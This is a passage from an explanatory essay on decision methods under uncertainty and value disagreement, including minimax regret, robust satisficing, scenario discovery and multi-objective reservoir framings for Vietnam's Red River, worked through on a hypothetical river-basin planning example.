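The anglers would press for the first range and the towns for the last. Both ranges include 0.5 and sound moderate. If an AI adviser reported that "B is robust to disagreement about the weights", the claim would be meaningless unless the adviser also gave the range.

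Including every weight that any resident holds gives the most extreme residents control over the result, even though it looks neutral. An option's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so people in the middle can change their minds without affecting the result. Leaving out the extremes requires a reason for ignoring those residents, and that reason is a judgment about values.

Anderson and Zachary found a similar pattern in a real decision, though its scenarios differed in their factual assumptions. Each year, Great Britain's electricity system operator recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a coming winter. Its 2015 report used minimax regret to compare options across 19 scenarios. Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme scenarios alone give the same answer as all 19, 47.8 gigawatts. Changing the other 17 would make no difference unless one became more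 extreme than those two. The operator avoided assigning probabilities, but its choice of which extreme scenarios to include was about as hard to justify as probabilities would have been. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts also expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

The boundary can also be softer. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) multiplies the regret in each state of the world by the degree to which that state belongs in the set, which generally changes the choice. The same method works for weights. Suppose weights between 0.45 and 0.55 count fully and all others count at one tenth. The largest adjusted regret is then 7 for A and C and 8.5 for B, so B loses. If the others count at one fifth, A and C rise to 14 and B wins. The authority can then avoid excluding anyone outright, but it has to specify how much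 the outlying views count.

### A plan that nobody picks can change the choice

Suppose the authority has a different pair of plans. P scores 60 on supply and 40 on the river, and Q scores 45 and 60. The towns care only about supply and the anglers only about the river. Compared with their best option, the anglers lose 20 points under P and the towns lose 15 under Q, so minimax regret selects Q, which has the smaller maximum loss.

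Then someone proposes plan R, which rates 75 on supply and 10 on the river.

| Plan | Supply | River | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Q | 45 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| R | 75 | 10 | – | 50 |

The towns' best option now scores 75, so their regret from Q rises from 15 to 30, and minimax regret switches to P. R has by far the largest regret, so the rule doesn't pick it. Decision theorists call this a failure of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that an option nobody chooses shouldn't affect the choice among the rest.

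The towns therefore have a motive to propose R even if they never expect anyone to build it. Anderson and Zachary warn of this kind of gaming when several firms compete for a planner's approval. They prove that any option that is strictly best in at least one scenario can be made to win by adding a suitable new option, provided there is no limit on how good or bad the new option can be. An AI adviser that drew up its own list of options could produce the same effect without anyone intending it.

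Comparing plans two at a time can also produce a circular ranking. Suppose three residents rate plan X at 0, 10 and 30, plan Y at 30, 0 and 10, and plan Z at 10, 30 and 0. Minimax regret ranks Y above X, because choosing X would leave the first resident 30 points worse off than under Y, while choosing Y would leave nobody more than 20 points worse off than under X. In the same way, it ranks Z above Y and X above Z.

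Adding the useless plan D, which reversed the result of a normalised weighted score in the previous section, could not affect minimax regret on fixed scales, because regret depends on the best available score and D is never the best at anything. *Maximin Safety* (2015) derives this protection against dominated "decoys" from a weaker independence condition that minimax regret satisfies. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a version of this condition as an axiom for a form of minimax regret. That version covers any added option that is never strictly the best, so it does not cover R, which is the best plan for supply.

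One possible repair is to measure each plan against the median option instead of the best. Anderson and Zachary suggest that this makes gaming harder, since one extreme proposal moves a median less. But adding R still switches the choice from Q to P. Without R, the largest shortfall from the median is 10 for P and 7.5 for Q, and with R it is 0 for P and 15 for Q.

A second theorem of theirs shows why repairs are hard to find. If there are at least three options, any rule that satisfies independence and picks an option by minimising a continuous function of its regrets, where a larger regret never counts in an option's favour, must be equivalent to minimising expected cost with some fixed set of probabilities. This is because changing a third option can raise or lower the regrets of the other two by the same amount in one future, and only a weighted total with fixed weights keeps their order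 through every such change. The theorem concerns futures, but the algebra is the same if stakeholders take their place. A regret rule of this kind whose choice between the other options did not depend on R would have to give the towns and the anglers fixed weights, but the authority turned to regret because nobody could agree on those weights.

### Is dependence on the menu a fault?

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should have no influence on the choice among the others. The economist Charles Manski thinks this objection has less force than it seems. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), he argues that people want to choose well from the options they actually have, so how they would choose from a different list doesn't matter. He also says that Chernoff reported an intuition and never argued that minimax regret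 leads to worse outcomes. In Manski's view, the only rules everyone should accept are those against choosing dominated options. He considers minimax regret and maximising expected utility both reasonable ways to choose among the rest.

R's influence can also be defended. Before anyone proposed R, the towns could complain that Q gave them 15 points fewer than the best plan available. Once they know that 75 was possible, the shortfall is 30 points. If regret measures how much a group gives up for the sake of others, then a feasible plan that serves the group better is relevant, even if it is too one-sided to build.

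Manski's reply assumes a single decision-maker, a single measure of welfare and a fixed list of options, none of which the river authority has. When the people affected by the decision can add to the list, the choice the authority "actually faces" depends partly on what they propose. The reply is more convincing if an independent party settles the list before anyone calculates regret, or if every proposal has to be a plan that somebody is prepared to carry out.

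### Optimising over a set of weights

With only three plans, the authority can check every regret by hand. For a problem with millions of possible designs, analysts can use *robust optimisation*, which searches for the design with the best worst-case result over a whole set of weights. This is the maximin formula above, with W as the source of uncertainty. A weighted score changes linearly with the weights, so if W has straight edges, the worst case always lies at one of its corners and the computer needs to check only those. When w runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the worst-case score is 51.5 for A and C and 50 for B. When w runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case score for A and C falls to 48, so B has the best worst case.

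*Preference-robust optimisation* builds the set of weights from the preferences people have revealed. Boresta and colleagues (2026), whose healthcare study used weights generated by language models, review several versions. In one, by Vayanos and colleagues, the system asks people to compare pairs of options and removes the weights that are inconsistent with each answer.

Suppose a resident who has said nothing about w prefers P to Q. Then 60w + 40(1 − w) must exceed 45w + 60(1 − w), so w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A is the best of the original three plans for every remaining weight, so this one answer is enough to choose A, even though w could still be anywhere between 0.57 and 1.

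A low maximum regret is enough for choosing from one set of options. But *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that it doesn't show that the system has learned the person's weights accurately, and that the guarantee generally doesn't carry over to a different set. The paper therefore aims to estimate the weights themselves.

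Questions of this kind reduce uncertainty about what one person wants, but not disagreement between people. If the towns prefer P and the anglers prefer Q, no single weight is consistent with both answers, so a system that pooled them would have no weights left. It could keep a separate set of weights for each group and protect against the worst case across both. The result would then depend on the most extreme weights again, and more questions might only confirm how far apart the groups are.

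### Counting the weights that favour each plan

The methods so far use only the worst case, whereas *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* covers the whole range of weights. The analyst draws thousands of weights at random, ranks the options for each draw, and reports how often each option takes each place. With w equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the results for the basin plans are as follows.

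| Plan | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| B | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| C | 50% | 7% | 43% |

This tells residents more than a single winner would. B is nobody's first choice, but it usually comes second, while A and C each come last for more than 40% of the weights. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar idea to the design of ground vehicles. It treats the weights as random and finds which designs in the Pareto set are most likely to be best, and which design variables account for the differences.

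The percentages depend on the distribution from which the analyst draws the weights. Treating all weights as equally likely is also an assumption, and its effect depends on the scales. Rating the river from 0 to 10, as in the earlier example, raises A's share of first places from 50 to 91 percent. The percentages also don't measure how many people favor each option. If nine tenths of the residents put w near 0.8, a report that A is best for "50 percent of preferences" would badly mislead them. The analyst could instead draw the weights from a survey, which would make the result resemble a vote.

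Similar options can split first places between them, as similar candidates split a vote. Suppose an engineer proposes a variant of A that rates 92 on supply and 16 on the river. The variant is best when w is above two thirds, which leaves A with 17 percent of first places and the variant with 33. C still has 50 percent and now leads, although the combined share of the supply-heavy plans hasn't changed.

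### Robust satisficing and its critics

RAND's Robust Decision Making often comes with the advice to prefer plans that do acceptably well across a wide range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether this is a sound rule for choosing. They consider only uncertainty about facts and explicitly set aside disagreement about how to value outcomes, so applying their arguments to weights extends their work.

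Their motivation for robust satisficing is distrust of best guesses. A policy that is best on someone's best estimate of the probabilities may be disastrous on other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out. They borrow the image of a committee whose members each hold a different opinion about the odds. A rule that permits any policy favoured by at least one member gives individual members too much power. A rule based only on the most pessimistic member, or on the most pessimistic and the most optimistic, ignores everyone else. Robust satisficing depends on how many members find a policy acceptable. Minimax regret over a range of weights is open to the same objection as the rules based on extremes, because only the two ends of the range matter.

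The phrase "how many" is a problem because a range of probabilities contains infinitely many members, so counting them requires a measure of how large one part of the range is compared with another. That measure looks very much like a probability distribution over the members. Savage had pointed out that anyone who has probabilities for different sets of odds can average them into a single set. In that case the uncertainty was never deep, and the decision-maker might as well maximise expected value. It is natural to suspect that the rule relies on such a distribution, because an acknowledged forerunner, the management scientist Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, explicitly treats all probability assignments as equally likely. It then picks the option that is best for the largest share of them, much as acceptability analysis does with weights.

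Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a measure over the committee is a probability only if exactly one member is right. Many philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, no precise set of odds is right, and the proper response is an imprecise opinion. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply will be, since researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of probability assignments, because exactly one future will happen. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making usually count futures. If they prefer a plan because it succeeds in 800 of 1,000 simulated futures, it is hard for them to deny that they are implicitly using probabilities.

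The reply works better for weights. A town resident with w = 0.8 and an angler with w = 0.2 may not be estimating the same correct number, so a share of the weights need not be a probability. It is a decision about whose views count and how much. Counting evenly from 0 to 1 treats every weight equally, whether a thousand residents hold it or none. If the authority treats the shares as probabilities and averages the scores, it gets an ordinary weighted sum at the average weight, which again rules out B.

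Settling for "good enough" also needs a defence, because Starr's criterion is robust too and counts the cases in which an option is best. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, had in mind people who look at options one at a time and save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. That defence doesn't help an authority that already has all its plans to compare. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that choosing less than the best can be rational even when the better option takes no extra effort or expense. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid that commitment by treating satisficing as necessary but not sufficient for a good choice, so they can still reject dominated options on other grounds.

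Their own argument for satisficing comes from voting theory. Suppose 60 percent of voters favour combining a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 percent favour the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide evenly, the tax alone wins with 40 percent against 30 percent for each version. Starr's criterion can split support between similar options in the same way, as acceptability analysis did with the variant of A. Approval voting avoids this because people vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of the combined policy can back both versions. Robust satisficing works similarly, since each set of odds counts in favour of every policy that meets the standard under those odds.

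This protection holds only if the standard is fixed. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making commonly define "acceptable" as low regret, so whether a plan is acceptable again depends on the other options. Suppose the authority accepts any plan with no more than 20 points of regret for either the towns or the anglers. P and Q both pass, but adding R raises Q's regret for the towns to 30, and Q fails. With a fixed standard of 40 on each objective, P and Q pass whether or not R is on the list. Lempert and two RAND colleagues defended regret in 2003, arguing that decision-makers want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". Mogensen and Thorstad consider immunity to options like R much more important. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect that ended life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, in which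 case regret would be zero.

They concede that approval voting beats plurality voting but may not beat every other method, and some of the alternatives use no threshold. They also note that nobody has yet been able to observe the long-run results of policies chosen this way, so the case for the rule has to rest mainly on argument.

For the river authority, a fixed standard removes the incentive to propose plans like R but shifts the dispute to what the standard should be. B passes at every weight if the standard is a weighted score of 50, but at none if it is 51. With the standard at 50, A and C each pass at 57 percent of the weights.

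## Finding which values and futures change the recommendation

A result such as "A passes at 57 percent of the weights" doesn't show which weights those are or whether a drier climate would change them. Scenario discovery provides this information as a short rule, such as "the plan fails if inflow falls by more than 15 percent and demand grows". Researchers at RAND developed the method in the early 2000s, mainly for uncertainty about facts. But the same algorithms can also take value weights as inputs, and the results can then help people work out whether they disagree about how much rain will fall or about how much the river matters.

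### From a thousand cases to one box

ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, set out the procedure. The analyst samples the uncertain inputs, for example 1,000 combinations of inflow, demand and building cost, and runs a simulation for each. Next, the analyst marks the cases of interest, often those in which a plan misses some standard. An algorithm then looks for ranges of the inputs that contain many marked cases and few others. The analyst may repeat the search to find failures that the first rule missed.

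The most widely used algorithm is the *Patient Rule Induction Method* (PRIM), published by Friedman and Fisher in 1999. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of the 1,000 cases. PRIM starts with a box that contains every case, so 20 percent of the cases in it are failures. It tries cutting a thin slice, say a tenth of the cases, off each end of each input's range, and keeps the cut that most raises the share of failures. If the 100 cases with the mildest fall in inflow include only 2 failures, removing them leaves 198 failures in 900 cases, or 22 percent. PRIM then repeats this on the smaller box. It is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does limited damage. When the peeling ends, a "pasting" step checks whether putting any thin slices back would improve the box.

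After about 16 cuts, the box might hold 180 cases, of which 150 are failures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the box contains, here 150/200, or 75 percent. *Density* is the share of cases in the box that are failures, here 150/180, or 83 percent. The rule misses 50 failures and includes 30 cases in which the plan works. Analysts also want a rule that people can understand, which they usually judge by how many inputs it restricts.

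Improving one of these measures often makes another worse. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software, uses a dataset of 882 cases, of which 89 are of interest. PRIM's first box has a density of 100 percent but a coverage of only 51 percent, and it restricts six inputs. In these data, this box would raise no false alarms but would miss 44 of the 89 cases. A larger box from earlier in the peeling would catch more of them. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, points out that choosing a box is a problem with several objectives, although the usual algorithms pursue only one and leave the trade-off for afterwards. The choice is also a value judgment if, for example, a missed failure would leave a town without water and a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary pipeline.

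### Trees and slanted boundaries

*Classification and Regression Trees* describes an algorithm, CART, that splits the cases instead of trimming them. At each step, CART makes the cut that best separates failures from successes, then does the same within each resulting group. It usually measures separation by Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is twice the product of their shares. With 200 failures in 1,000 cases, the impurity is 0.32, and it falls to zero when every case in a group has the same outcome.

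A CART tree can describe several regions at once. *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Bonham, 2023) gives an example from the Colorado River, where a reservoir policy might fail if streamflow is below 90 percent of average and demand is above 110 percent, or if demand exceeds 130 percent at any streamflow. PRIM would need more than one box to describe these conditions. However, CART takes the best immediate cut at each step, which can miss the overall pattern, and it tends to produce many branches.

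PRIM and CART cut parallel to the axes, so they approximate a slanted boundary with steps. For instance, if a plan fails whenever demand exceeds inflow, no single limit on either input describes the failures. Ter Horst and colleagues used artificial shapes with known boundaries to compare PRIM and CART with a kind of tree that can make slanted cuts. The slanted trees did no better overall, and they produce rules that are hard to explain, such as "0.6 × GDP growth − 0.4 × fuel price + 1.2 × investment risk ≤ 2.5".

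Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona (2024), in *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, review the wider family of methods and recommend choosing one that people can interpret for the purpose at hand, such as comparing policies. In a thesis that contains an earlier version of the review, Bonham adds that a more flexible method isn't always more accurate, and advises judging accuracy on cases not used for fitting.

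### A map of weights and inflow

The river basin's residents may disagree about future inflow as well as about w, the weight on water supply. Suppose inflow falls by x percent and, to keep the example simple, only plan A's supply rating suffers, dropping to 90 − 2x. The weighted scores are then

A: 20 + (70 − 2x)w

B: 50

C: 90 − 70w

When x is below 35, A beats C if w is above 35/(70 − x), and A beats B if w is above 15/(35 − x). B beats C if w is above 4/7 (about 0.57), whatever the inflow.

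| Fall in inflow | C wins | B wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | w below 0.50 | never | w above 0.50 |
| 5% | w below 0.54 | never | w above 0.54 |
| 10% | w below 0.57 | w from 0.57 to 0.60 | w above 0.60 |
| 15% | w below 0.57 | w from 0.57 to 0.75 | w above 0.75 |
| 25% | w below 0.57 | w above 0.57 | never |

B is not the best option at any weight until x exceeds 8.75 percent. Above that, B is best at some weights because A has become worse. Once x exceeds 20 percent, A is never best, and B is best for every w above 4/7.

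Two town residents both put w at 0.7, but one expects inflow to fall by 5 percent and wants A, while the other expects 20 percent and wants B. They disagree only about rainfall, so a forecast could settle the matter if it put the drop in inflow clearly above or below 13.6 percent, the point where B overtakes A for them. An angler with w = 0.3 wants C at every level of inflow, so no forecast would change that choice. Someone with w = 0.52 wants A if inflow holds steady but C if it falls by more than about 3 percent, and so has the most reason to ask for a precise forecast.

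People often disagree about values and facts at the same time. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, uses Dan Kahan's survey work on public understanding of climate science to argue that disagreements over values often become disagreements over facts. Suppose the angler expects a 20 percent fall in inflow and the town resident expects 5 percent. They might spend the whole meeting arguing about the forecast. If each adopted the other's forecast, the angler would still choose C, but the town resident would move from A to B. Agreeing on a 20 percent fall would therefore narrow the dispute but not end it. The town resident would rate C 9 points below the best plan, instead of 21.

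PRIM can summarise this map in a sentence, but with some loss, because no box exactly fits the curved boundary. If the analyst samples w evenly from 0 to 1 and x from 0 to 30, A wins in 23 percent of cases. The box "w above 0.6 and inflow down by less than 10 percent" has 100 percent density and 58 percent coverage. Widening it to "w above 0.55 and inflow down by less than 15 percent" raises coverage to 88 percent but lowers density to 90 percent.

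An AI adviser could give users a rule like this instead of saying "A is best". It would need a simulation of the basin to do so. Also, the evidence for scenario discovery comes from planning models, not AI advisers.

### Three worldviews beside a lake

The map varies one weight and one fact. Lempert and Turner (2021), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, studied a harder case, in which the parties disagree about the nature of the problem itself. They adapted the lake model, a common test problem in which pollution past a threshold can ruin a lake. In their version, a town beside a pristine lake is considering a development that would help some current and new residents, harm others and add pollution. Nobody knows where the threshold is or how much pollution the development would cause.

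The study took its three worldviews from cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas pioneered. A table in *World Views* summarises them. Hierarchists think nature tolerates use within limits, and they value stability and control. Egalitarians see nature as fragile, and they value equality and prevention. Individualists see nature as robust, and they value growth and the freedom to adapt.

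*Value personas based quantitative decision support* (Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte, 2023) explains how these descriptions became a model. Each worldview determined the values of uncertain inputs, some relationships in the system, and the objectives. Hierarchists and individualists shared an adaptive policy, in which regulation equals b × (pollution − target) + c × (warning signal). The search set the target and the strengths b and c. The alternative, a fixed level of regulation, suited the egalitarians.

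Lempert and Turner then ran a separate Robust Decision Making analysis for each worldview, which gave each one its own Pareto set. To see how one group's strategy looked to another group, they measured the distance from the strategy's outcomes to the nearest point on the other group's Pareto surface. This distance is a form of regret that needs no value weights, although it still depends on how the analyst scales the different outcomes. A "utopia–dystopia matrix" displays the results, with a row for each strategy and a column for each worldview that might turn out to be right.

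The comparison led them to redesign the policy to make it more acceptable to egalitarians. The new version holds regulation constant until the development's pollution intensity drops below a threshold. They then searched for strategies that did well under several worldviews at once, aiming for ones "independently consistent with each worldview" so that each group could accept the same plan for its own reasons.

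No townspeople took part, so the study shows that analysts can find compromises between three positions they encoded themselves. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, welcomes the approach, notes that the study was not intended to put it into practice, and compares it with a three-year process in an Italian town at risk of landslides. Researchers there grouped the views from 43 interviews into three competing narratives. Participants picked the narrative closest to their own view and rewrote it. Each group then designed a plan with technical experts, and the groups negotiated a compromise. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks the matrix could have helped with the negotiation, but worries that such sophisticated tools may keep some people from taking part. Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, would rather first ask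 stakeholders what concerns them and then build a model to address it.

The numerical results may also be fragile. Schönwandt and colleagues reran the three worldviews with the same parameters and got markedly different strategies. The egalitarian Pareto set, for example, shrank from a range of strategies to one. They used different optimisation software and didn't know the original random seed. They also stopped each search at 10,000 iterations, although their own tests suggested that full convergence takes about 80,000. The discrepancy may therefore reflect an unfinished search, but a resident shown only one run would have no way to know that.

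They then replaced the three worldviews with 49 "value personas", built from low, medium and high settings on four values. Personas with only slightly different values sometimes ended up with very different strategies. The paper does not look for a strategy that would suit all 49.

### Who gains and who loses

Marking each case as a success or a failure can hide who bears the failure, which is what people care about most. *Accounting for multisectoral dynamics in supporting equitable adaptation planning* (Jafino, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2021) examines how policies and outside conditions change which rice farmers win and lose in the Vietnam Mekong Delta. Flood protection there has mainly benefited large-scale farmers and harmed small-scale ones. Jafino and colleagues modelled flooding, sediment, soil fertility and farmers' land use to estimate profits in each district. Inequality between districts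 responded non-linearly, so planners could not predict the effect of a large change by scaling up the effect of a small one.

Standard PRIM cannot sort cases into several such patterns because it works only with two classes (*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, 2016). Jafino and Kwakkel (2021), in *A novel concurrent approach for multiclass scenario discovery using Multivariate Regression Trees*, compared two alternatives on the Mekong model. The first groups the simulated cases by their pattern of inequality and then looks for the conditions behind each group. The second grows a single tree that finds the patterns and their conditions together. Both separated the patterns about equally well. The single tree separated the conditions much better, but it produced more regions, so there is more to explain to a planner.

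Bonham describes other ways to classify outcomes, such as grouping cases by how a reservoir's level changes over time. Two policies with the same average storage may look equally good until the analyst sees that the reservoir runs low early under one and late under the other.

### How sampling choices shape the answer

An algorithm can only find conditions within the ranges that the analyst sampled. Suppose the river authority samples falls in inflow only up to 10 percent. The rule "A wins when w is above 0.55" then has 96 percent coverage and 98 percent density. The rule doesn't include inflow, so the dispute seems to be about values alone. If the authority instead surveys only town residents with w above 0.6, C never wins and the dispute seems to be about rainfall alone. The boundary formulas are the same in both cases, so the authority should publish the map and the sampled ranges along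 with any box.

The definition of failure matters as much. If A fails when its supply rating drops below 70, it fails once inflow falls by more than 10 percent, but with a threshold of 50, inflow must fall by more than 20 percent. If falls are sampled evenly from 0 to 30 percent, lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 reduces the failure rate from two thirds to one third. Bonham suggests analysts can avoid a pass-or-fail threshold by working with the full range of performance, though decision-makers may find the results harder to interpret.

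Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If hot, dry years bring both low inflow and high demand, a sample that varies the two independently will contain many unlikely combinations, and the density of a box will not be the probability of failure. Correlation can also make it hard to tell which input caused a result. In the lake model, the strength of a persona's concern for nature helped set both its preference for fixed regulation and the pollution level it treated as critical. Every persona that favoured purely fixed regulation had poor economic results, but this does not show that fixed regulation harms the economy. Schönwandt and colleagues suspect that these personas' low critical pollution level held the economy back.

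This encoding also makes a physical property of the lake depend on someone's values. The critical level is 0.2 for a persona that cares strongly about nature and rules, and 0.9 for one that values change and disregards nature. People may well form beliefs this way, but the lake has only one critical level. To separate disagreement about values from disagreement about the lake, an analyst could give both personas the same critical level and see how much disagreement remains, just as the angler and the town resident could swap forecasts.

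The most basic objection is that sampling w in the same way as x treats a moral question as a fact not yet known. The authority could build A, watch the river gauges and turn to B if inflow fell far enough, but no gauge can measure the correct w. Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers, and a resident who is unsure of their own priorities can reasonably explore several weights. But different residents hold different weights, so a box such as "w above 0.6 and inflow down by less than 10 percent" describes when A is best for one person. It doesn't determine what the authority should build when some residents' weights are above 0.6 and others' are below.

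Evidence may not settle even a dispute that the map traces to rainfall. Linnerooth-Bayer warns that when people construct their facts to support a worldview, trying to close the gaps in knowledge can be futile or make matters worse. Lempert and Turner recognise that a facilitator also has to decide how far a group's beliefs can depart from current science before the analysis leaves them out. If some townspeople insist that inflow will rise, the authority has to decide whether to extend the map to include that future.

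## Simulation studies of rivers and city water supply

The river basin example has three plans, two ratings and one uncertain forecast. Researchers have tried the same methods on computer models of real rivers and city water systems, where a plan may be a rule for operating several dams and its ratings come from thousands of simulated years. Analysts can change the *problem framing* (the objectives, measures, constraints and options they choose before optimisation starts), run the search again, and see which plans drop out and who is worse off as a result. But the model contains no residents, so it cannot show which plan people would choose or whether they would accept a compromise.

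### Four framings of the Red River

Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival framings*, ran such a test on Vietnam's Red River. Its dams generate electricity, supply water to farms and fisheries in the delta, and protect Hanoi, which lies behind dikes 13.4 metres high. These purposes conflict because a dam generates more power when its reservoir is full but needs empty space there to hold back a flood.

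The model covers the four largest reservoirs. An operating policy is a formula that takes six inputs (the water stored in each reservoir, the total inflow and the day of the year) and returns the day's release from each dam. An evolutionary search tuned the formula's 176 adjustable numbers, testing each candidate policy on artificial river flows that resemble the historical record but cover a wider range of conditions. The search kept the objectives separate, so nobody set weights between them.

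Quinn and colleagues ran the search under four framings. All four include hydropower, water shortages and floods, but they measure them differently.

| Framing | Simulated flows | Hydropower and water shortages | Floods at Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 runs of 20 years | 20-year average, in the worst of the 50 runs | 20-year average of a damage score, in the worst of the 50 runs |
| Worst first percentile | 1,000 single years | A 1-in-100 bad year | Height of the 100-year flood; time above 6 metres in a 1-in-100 bad year |
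| Expected value | 1,000 single years | An average year | Height of the 100-year flood; time above 6 metres in an average year |
| Expected value and steadiness | 1,000 single years | An average year, plus how much hydropower varies between years | Same as for expected value |

The damage score in the first framing rises slowly while the river at Hanoi is between 6 and 11.25 metres and very steeply above that. A Vietnamese flood-control committee suggested this score, and the framing was meant to satisfy the agriculture ministry's wish for cautious policies. The other three framings use no damage score and instead require the 100-year flood, the level the river exceeds in 1 percent of years, to stay below the top of the dikes.

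After the search, Quinn and colleagues retested the policies on 100 times as many flows (5,000 runs of 20 years or 100,000 single years). They also rated every policy on the objectives of the other framings.

### How the cautious framing let large floods through

Several policies from the worst-case framing failed the 100-year standard, meaning that a 100-year flood would overtop Hanoi's dikes. The same group of policies did well on hydropower by every framing's measure, so the framing favoured electricity in practice, although it was designed to be especially cautious about floods.

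The names of the framings are confusing. The worst-case framing is the one that minimises *expected* flood damage, because it averages damage over 20 years and then takes the worst of the 50 runs. The expected-value framings never average flood heights, because an average year poses no danger to the city.

Averaging hides the difference between many small floods and one disaster. If one policy causes 1 unit of damage every year for 20 years, and another causes none for 19 years and 20 units in the last, both average 1 unit a year. The steep part of the damage score should have penalized the disaster heavily, but averaging in dry years with little or no damage reduced the penalty.

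Quinn and colleagues then looked at how a compromise policy from the worst-case framing ran the dams. It kept the water high at Hoa Binh, the last reservoir before Hanoi on the largest tributary, to generate power. It relied on Thac Ba, which has only about an eighth of the total storage, to catch floods. In a wet season the large reservoirs filled and had to spill while the smaller ones still had room. A compromise policy from the first-percentile framing released water earlier, so the river rose gradually as the reservoirs filled. The river overtopped the dikes only when the whole system was full.

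This comparison is somewhat unfair to the worst-case framing, which did not require policies to meet the 100-year standard. The search for first-percentile policies did require it. It is more informative that those policies still met the standard on the larger set of flows and scored well on the damage measure, which their search had not used.

### Why the worst case kept changing

The worst result in a sample depends heavily on luck. Suppose that under some policy, each 20-year run has a 1 percent chance of containing a disastrous flood. There is about a 60 percent chance that none of the 50 runs contains one, which would make the policy look safe. In 5,000 runs, at least one such flood is practically certain.

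In the second test, nearly all the policies scored worse on the worst-case measures, including those the search had optimised for something else. Quinn and colleagues therefore attributed the decline to the measures rather than the policies. This did little harm for hydropower, because the policies stayed in roughly the same order. But flood damage has no upper limit, and some policies that had looked poor in the first test looked fairly good in the second. Officials choosing from the original Pareto set would have been comparing trade-offs that were partly noise.

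The first-percentile measures were much more reliable. The worst first percentile in 1,000 simulated years is roughly the tenth-worst year, so a single freak flood cannot determine it. The 100-year flood levels of the expected-value policies rose in the second test, while those of the first-percentile and worst-case policies did not rise systematically. This suggests that the flood measure was sound but the search had fitted the expected-value policies too closely to the years it used.

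These results weaken the case for maximin, at least when possible losses have no upper limit and the analyst can only estimate them from a sample. Anderson and Zachary objected that one or two extreme scenarios can decide a worst-case comparison. On the Red River, the extreme cases also changed with each new sample.

### A value choice inside a single objective

Part of this result comes from a modelling mistake, because the formula did not reflect the caution the ministry wanted. But correcting the formula reveals choices that better modelling cannot settle.

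Flood protection involved two conflicting objectives. The policy with the lowest 100-year flood lets the river at Hanoi run moderately high through the monsoon, which leaves room in the reservoirs for a large flood. The river then passes 6 metres more often, which puts pressure on the dikes for longer, but it passes 11.25 metres less often. Combining the two objectives into a single flood score would settle this trade-off without anyone noticing. The first-percentile policies also generate less electricity in an average year. Before officials see any plans, whoever writes the flood measure can largely decide how much power to give up for protection against a rare flood.

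The fourth framing shows that pursuing a reasonable-sounding objective, steady hydropower, can lead to poor results. It measures steadiness by the standard deviation, which penalises unusually good years as much as bad ones. The steadiest policies produced about as much power in an *average* year as the first-percentile policies produced in a 1-in-100 bad year. The first-percentile framing penalises only the bad years, so it achieved fairly steady output while giving up less power.

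Consulting the Vietnamese agencies did not prevent these problems. The agencies had suggested the damage score and accepted the measure of water shortages. If Quinn and colleagues had stopped there, the worst-case policies would have looked acceptable. Their remedy is to try several framings and rate each one's policies by the standards of the others. This takes a lot of computing, about 2.1 million processor-hours in their study.

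The method also cannot reveal a conflict that no framing includes. All four framings measure water shortages in the delta as one total, so none could show a conflict between rice growers and fish farmers, even though crops account for 58 percent of demand there and fisheries for 29 percent. The worst-case and first-percentile framings also differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement came from dropping the damage score and how much from adding the 100-year requirement.

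The 2017 study assumed that the river's flow patterns would not change. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring How Changing Monsoonal Dynamics and Human Pressures Challenge Multi-Reservoir Management*, dropped that assumption and used scenario discovery to find when the policies fail. Hydropower still performed well, but flood protection was at risk if average flows rose, if the difference between wet and dry seasons grew, or if flows varied more from year to year. The system could meet higher farm demand only if the river carried more water, which would increase flood risk. A well-chosen flood measure therefore protects Hanoi only if the assumptions about the river's flow are correct.

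An AI adviser would face the same difficulty if it used a flood measure that someone else had written. Even if it presented a complete Pareto set without weights, every plan could still reflect the measure's bias. The Red River work didn't test this on an AI adviser, but the problem comes from the measure, whatever kind of program uses it.

### Merging measures in Texas

Quinn and colleagues kept their objectives apart partly because of work by Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka on the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas. According to Kasprzyk (2010), the valley uses 85 percent of its water for irrigation and has an active water market, so a city there can include purchases in its portfolio of water supplies. In *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives*, the three researchers compared searches that combined several measures into a few objectives with searches that kept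 more of them separate. They found that combining the objectives biased the choice of portfolio.

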